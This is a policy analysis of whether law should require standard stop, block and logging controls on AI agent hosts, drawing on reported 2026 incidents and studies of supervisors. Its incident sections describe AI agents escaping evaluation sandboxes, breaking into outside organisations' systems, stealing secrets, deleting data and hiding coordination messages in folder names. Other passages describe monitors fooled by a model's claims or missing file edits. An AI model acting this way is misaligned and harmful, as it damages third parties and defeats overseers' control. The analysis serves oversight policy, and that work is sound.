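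Exempting hospitals would be a mistake, because a faulty agent can do the most harm there. If a hospital's blood-ordering agent starts requesting the wrong types, the hospital needs to stop the orders at once, but it also needs staff who can order blood by telephone and a current list of what is in stock. It would have to keep training staff in this rarely used procedure and practise the changeover regularly. An official who orders a stop should first check that this backup is ready, unless waiting would be more dangerous than stopping the agent without one.

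## The argument for a mandate, premise by premise

A law that made every host offer the same controls would be justified if six premises were true:

1. Agents cause harm that timely interruption would reduce.
2. Supervisors would notice the problem and act.
3. Hosts will not provide adequate controls unprompted.
4. A common interface adds something to a general duty to be able to stop an agent.
5. Regulators know enough to fix the interface now.
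6. The gains exceed the costs, including the cost of misuse.

The argument needs all six premises. If nobody watches the accounts-payable agent, for example, even a perfect stop command prevents nothing. The conclusion can be doubtful even when each premise is likely. If each premise had an 85% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be 0.85⁶, or about 38%.

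### Would interruption have reduced the harm?

The best-documented evidence comes from five incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. All five happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which developers turn off some safeguards to measure what a model can do. Most of what follows comes from the developers' own reports.

In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents were supposed to solve hacking exercises in an isolated environment. Some looked for the answers outside it and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives this timeline in its technical report:

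- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through a weakness in an internal service. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some unauthorised internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the service to exchange messages, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- **4–7 July:** The agents' activity brought the service down. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control, rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations.
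- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its production servers.
- **19–20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluations and connect them to the breach.

Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack before the host knew about it. According to The Record, Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that containment took two days from detection.

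A longer pause in late June or early July might have prevented the breach, but a pause only helps if someone uses the time to find the cause. When OpenAI interrupted the evaluations in early July, it fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted before its leaders understood that the agents were cooperating.

The events of 19 July are better evidence for a fast stop. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these included credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. At 16:48 an agent created another administrator account. A complete stop within two hours of the alert would have prevented both. But OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down the workloads that used this family of models, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It has since introduced Control Room,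 its central system for halting jobs.

Blocking might have worked earlier. OpenAI's Codex has an optional mode in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before they run. When OpenAI later tried this mode on a set of runs from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so the account of the decision on 27 June comes only from OpenAI.

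Anthropic's four incidents began with a configuration mistake that gave an outside partner's test environment internet access, although the models' instructions said it had none. Anthropic described three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added the fourth in a later assessment.

| Model | What it did | How it ended | What might have shortened it |
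|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran | The public package registry removed the package after about an hour | A block before publication; a later stop could not have recalled the package |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding | A block, or a stop once the attack began |
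| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped | A stop during the scan |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine | The model used up its token budget | A working abort command |

The last case is the clearest failure of a host control. The model had accidentally made its task impossible, so it issued a command to abort, which failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the host software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into the outside machine. A routine test of the abort command would probably have caught the fault.

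In the Opus 4.7 case, a supervisor would have had time to act. The run that Anthropic studied most closely contained about 2,074 actions. The model found the real company at about action 1,816 and deleted the account at about action 1,911. The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so at an even pace those 95 actions would have taken about 27 to 93 minutes.

However, nobody was watching the runs. Anthropic had records of every run but found three incidents, the earliest from April, only in July, when it searched 141,006 past runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. The two victims Anthropic could initially reach hadn't noticed anything either. The logs helped investigators afterwards, but they didn't shorten any of the incidents.

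These cases support the first premise, most strongly for blocking. But a mandate limited to firms that run hosts commercially for customers would not have covered any of them, because the developers were testing their own models. The cases also provide little evidence about ordinary losses such as duplicate payments.

One of Anthropic's examples from everyday work is closer to those losses. During a long session, an agent tried to end processes across about 2,000 computing units and delete training jobs running on hundreds of chips. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran.

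### Would supervisors notice and act?

OpenAI's staff noticed a problem on 27 June and chose not to stop it, so a control and an alert are not enough. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how well AI supervisors do when they can intervene in time.

The study simulated the back office of an online shop, where small AI agents issued refunds, cancelled orders, adjusted stock and sent emails. It used 87 recorded runs, chosen so that 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded. Five models each supervised every run without knowing how it ended. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and the agent's next action. It could let the action proceed or replace it, but could intervene only once per run.

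After an intervention, the researchers restored the simulation to that moment, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue. They did this five times, and another five times with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes recovers without help. The supervisor's score was the difference:

effect = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

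The net score averages this effect over all 87 runs and subtracts five points for every intervention, to represent the cost of interrupting.

| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs (points) | False alarms (of 25 good runs) | Net score | Tokens per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 | 1,732 |
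| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 | 1,008 |

The supervisors noticed almost every failing run, and each intervened in at least 59 of the 62, but they had more trouble choosing a correction that worked. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points on the same runs when it saw the whole record and knew the run had failed, but only 30.6 when it supervised live. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document, but the agent could still make its original mistake afterward. A company that chose a supervisor for how well it explains past failures might therefore get one that is worse at correcting live runs.

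The experiment covered only honest mistakes in one simulated business, with small models as agents and no human supervisors. Its supervisors also replaced the agent's action with a better one, whereas the proposed mandate would only let supervisors block an action. The agent would then have to find the right action itself, so the benefit might be smaller.

Failures were also far more common in the simulation than they would be in a working business. If only 1% of 10,000 runs were heading for failure, a supervisor that performed as Gemini did would intervene in about 95 of the 100 bad runs and about 792 of the 9,900 good ones. That is about eight false alarms for every real problem. False alarms did almost no harm in the simulation because the agents still finished their tasks, but they would matter more if each one paused a payment until the finance controller replied.

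People asked to approve every action do much worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

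An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

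The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. People may be more careful with their own company's money. But the decline during a session is hard to explain without fatigue, and a finance controller with 200 payments to approve would face the same problem.

People pay more attention to larger decisions. For example, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work. It therefore makes sense for a program to check routine actions and ask a person about a few important ones. Auto mode already does something similar, going back to asking the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

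Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new ones. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, in The Decoder, reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki says the share rose above 40% among the most experienced users. Their rate of interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9%. This suggests that many of them stop approving each step but still intervene when something looks wrong, which requires a reliable way to interrupt the agent.

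Automated supervisors have weaknesses of their own. In Anthropic's test on the first three of its incidents, auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Another monitor, which reviews runs afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A supervisor should therefore judge an agent's actions separately from the agent's explanation of them.

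*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed a far higher share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported, partly because it didn't check file edits. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, and the miss rate on hostile test cases from the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

This premise is weak if a mandate relies on people to approve each action, but much stronger if programs can use the controls and refer a few decisions to people who have time to think. Even then, someone has to take the warnings seriously, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

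### Will hosts provide adequate controls unprompted?

Large vendors have improved their controls quickly without being legally required to. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic built a check for its own tests that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also made auto mode the default in August and stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the extra computing that mode uses. Staufer and colleagues found that most agent products already document some way to pause or stop the agent.

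But both companies acted only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. They also face more public scrutiny than a small vendor does. Commercial pressure works best on features that customers can see, such as a stop button. A customer can't easily tell whether the button reaches every subagent or, as Khan's tests showed, whether a reported stop actually happened.

Feng and colleagues identify another problem that a market may not fix. An agent could subtly nudge users towards approving its requests, which would undermine the approval rule without removing it. A vendor might not notice, because more approvals make its product look more useful.

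Users are also part of the problem, since they start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic. A duty on hosts would not change that unless it also restricted the customer's settings.

The premise is therefore mostly false for a basic stop button, but true for accurate stop reports, complete logs and access for outside supervisors, which vendors have less to gain from providing.

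### What does sameness add?

A general duty to be able to stop an agent would have been enough to address most of the failures in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI needed to decide to stop its evaluations and then find all of them. Anthropic needed someone watching and a working abort command. Neither company's failures happened because its commands differed from its competitors'.

A common interface is most useful when the supervisor and the host belong to different organisations. For example, in response to its incidents, Anthropic now asks outside partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor each run continuously, and to end the exercise if the model goes beyond its permitted scope. Each partner may use its own host software and so have to build or adapt a monitor. If their hosts accepted the same commands, Anthropic could supply them all with one monitor.

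Canale and Soulis found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with downloadable weights, performed about as well as the best supervisor they tested. A small business could therefore afford good supervision from a company independent of its host, but only if the host let that company's supervisor connect. An independent supervisor is also less likely to share the blind spots of the model it is watching.

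A company that uses one host and trusts that host's supervisor would gain little from a standard interface. Private adapters can connect different hosts, as Microsoft's do, but someone has to maintain them, and a host can change its hooks without warning. The premise is strongest for companies with agents on several hosts and for anyone who supervises agents on a host that someone else runs.

### Is it too early to fix the interface?

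A design standard specifies how to build a product, while a performance standard specifies the result and leaves the method open. American car diagnostics use a design standard for the shape of the connector and a performance standard for the minimum share of trips on which a monitor must run. For an agent host, "accept this message with these fields" is a design standard, and "start nothing new within five seconds of a stop" is a performance standard.

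Performance rules usually leave more room for invention, because a vendor can replace an old method with a better one. They are also harder to enforce when the result is difficult to measure. An inspector can check a message's format in seconds but may need thousands of trials to show that a stop command rarely fails.

An interface mandate needs some design rules, since two programs can't communicate unless they agree on a format. This is the best argument for fixing part of the interface now. Many of the choices are arbitrary. The command could be called "stop" or "halt", as long as every host uses the same word. Each year more companies build their policies around one vendor's hooks, so a later standard will force more of them to rewrite their policies.

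The strongest argument for waiting is how fast good practice has changed. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's copy of an Anthropic study, Claude Code's default settings still required users to approve each action in February 2026. By mid-August, an automatic check had replaced that default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. A law passed that spring requiring a person to approve every command would have protected a method that caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and obstructed one that caught 89%.

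The interface might also leave out something important. OpenAI's agents cooperated by hiding messages in folder names. An interface designed around one agent, its subagents and its tools could log each new folder correctly without showing a supervisor that separate agents were working together. Vendors might then work on conforming to the standard instead of looking for problems it misses.

*Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants policymakers to make intervention possible without imposing rigid controls. Anthropic sells an agent host, so it has an interest in flexible rules, but the history of its product supports the advice.

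The change in Claude Code also shows that a law could safely standardize the point where a tool call is intercepted. The old approval prompt and the new automatic check both run just before the call, so a standard for that point would have survived the change, provided it didn't specify whether a person or a program had to decide. The premise is therefore reasonable for a few basic messages, such as a request to allow or block an action and a truthful reply to a stop command, but false for the procedures that people build on top of them.

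### Do the gains exceed the costs?

Nobody has measured how much money common controls would save, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The gain for one customer can be broken down as follows:

yearly gain = losses from agent errors × share a supervisor catches in time × share the control then prevents × chance the customer would otherwise lack the control

Suppose errors cost a business $2,000 a year, a supervisor catches half of them in time, the control prevents 60% of those losses, and the business has a 20% chance of lacking an adequate control without the mandate. The gain is

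$2,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = $120

At the compliance costs calculated earlier, $50 per customer for a large vendor and $10,000 for a very small one, the mandate is worthwhile for the large vendor's customers but clearly not for the small vendor's. Misuse reduces the gain further. If a common command raised the yearly chance of a malicious halt by 0.1 percentage points, and a halt cost the business $20,000, misuse would add $20 a year to the expected cost.

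The result depends heavily on how many errors the supervisor catches. If the supervisor caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the gain would fall to about $33, and the mandate would lose money even for the large vendor's customers.

Good supervision may be cheap. In ReplayRCA, supervisors produced roughly 9,000 to 79,000 tokens per run on average. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, checking one run a day would cost between $3 and $29 a year. A business with hundreds of runs a day would pay much more, and investigating false alarms could easily cost more than the checks.

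This calculation leaves out rare disasters, which could outweigh all the ordinary losses. The breach of Hugging Face shows that agents can do serious damage to people who never chose to use them. But preventing such disasters should count in favor of a mandate only if it covers the hosts where they are likely to start, and those may be developers' internal systems.

The premise is plausible for large hosts with good automated supervision, but doubtful for small hosts unless free shared code makes compliance far cheaper than in this example.

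### Alternatives to an immediate mandate

Legislators could get some of the benefits while relying on fewer premises, or on weaker versions of them.

| Policy | Interruption reduces harm | Supervisors act | Hosts fall short | Sameness adds value | Ready to fix the interface | Gains exceed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate mandate for all hosts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For all hosts |
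| Government purchasing rules | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Until the next contract | For government contracts |
| General duty with a safe harbour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | For the general duty |
| Liability for false refusals and stops | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | For the liability rule |
| Duty on high-risk uses or large hosts | Yes | Yes | Among those covered | Yes | Yes | For those covered |

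A government can require common controls in the agents it buys without showing that the market has failed, just as any customer can ask for a feature. If the interface works badly, officials can change it in the next contract without affecting other customers. They could also require vendors to demonstrate the controls before payment. Feng and colleagues suggest preparing national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators, which already test agents, to check that required features work properly. The main weakness is still that vendors that don't sell to the government can ignore the rules.

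The law could require every host to be able to stop its agents, block actions and keep a log, with a safe harbour that presumes a host complies if it follows a recognised standard. The American wiretap law worked this way. A host with a better method could still use it, so an early design would be less likely to hold back later ones. Small vendors would probably follow the standard anyway, since that would be cheaper than proving their own method works. But a weak standard would protect hosts with weak controls, so the regulator would need the power to withdraw recognition.

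**Liability.** Making hosts pay for false refusals and false stop reports would give vendors a reason to fix the hidden faults that Khan found, without the law prescribing any commands. The rule would do nothing when no one orders a stop, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June. It could also encourage hosts to answer every stop with "outcome unknown", since that answer can't be a false report. To prevent this, the law could limit how long a host may leave the outcome unknown once the bank or other tool has reported it.

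A mandate limited to high-risk uses or large hosts still depends on all six premises, but several of them are easier to satisfy. Large hosts can spread the cost over many customers, and oversight of high-risk uses can prevent larger losses.

A mandate limited to certain uses could miss some agents, because a general-purpose host may not know that a customer is using its agent to rank job applicants. A mandate limited to large hosts would exempt a small host whose agents pay thousands of invoices, and companies could move to small hosts to avoid the rules. A better test might combine the host's size with what its agents can do, such as move money or change production systems.

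A size-based duty could also cover developers' own tests, where all five of the 2026 incidents began. That would add only a few companies for a regulator to supervise.
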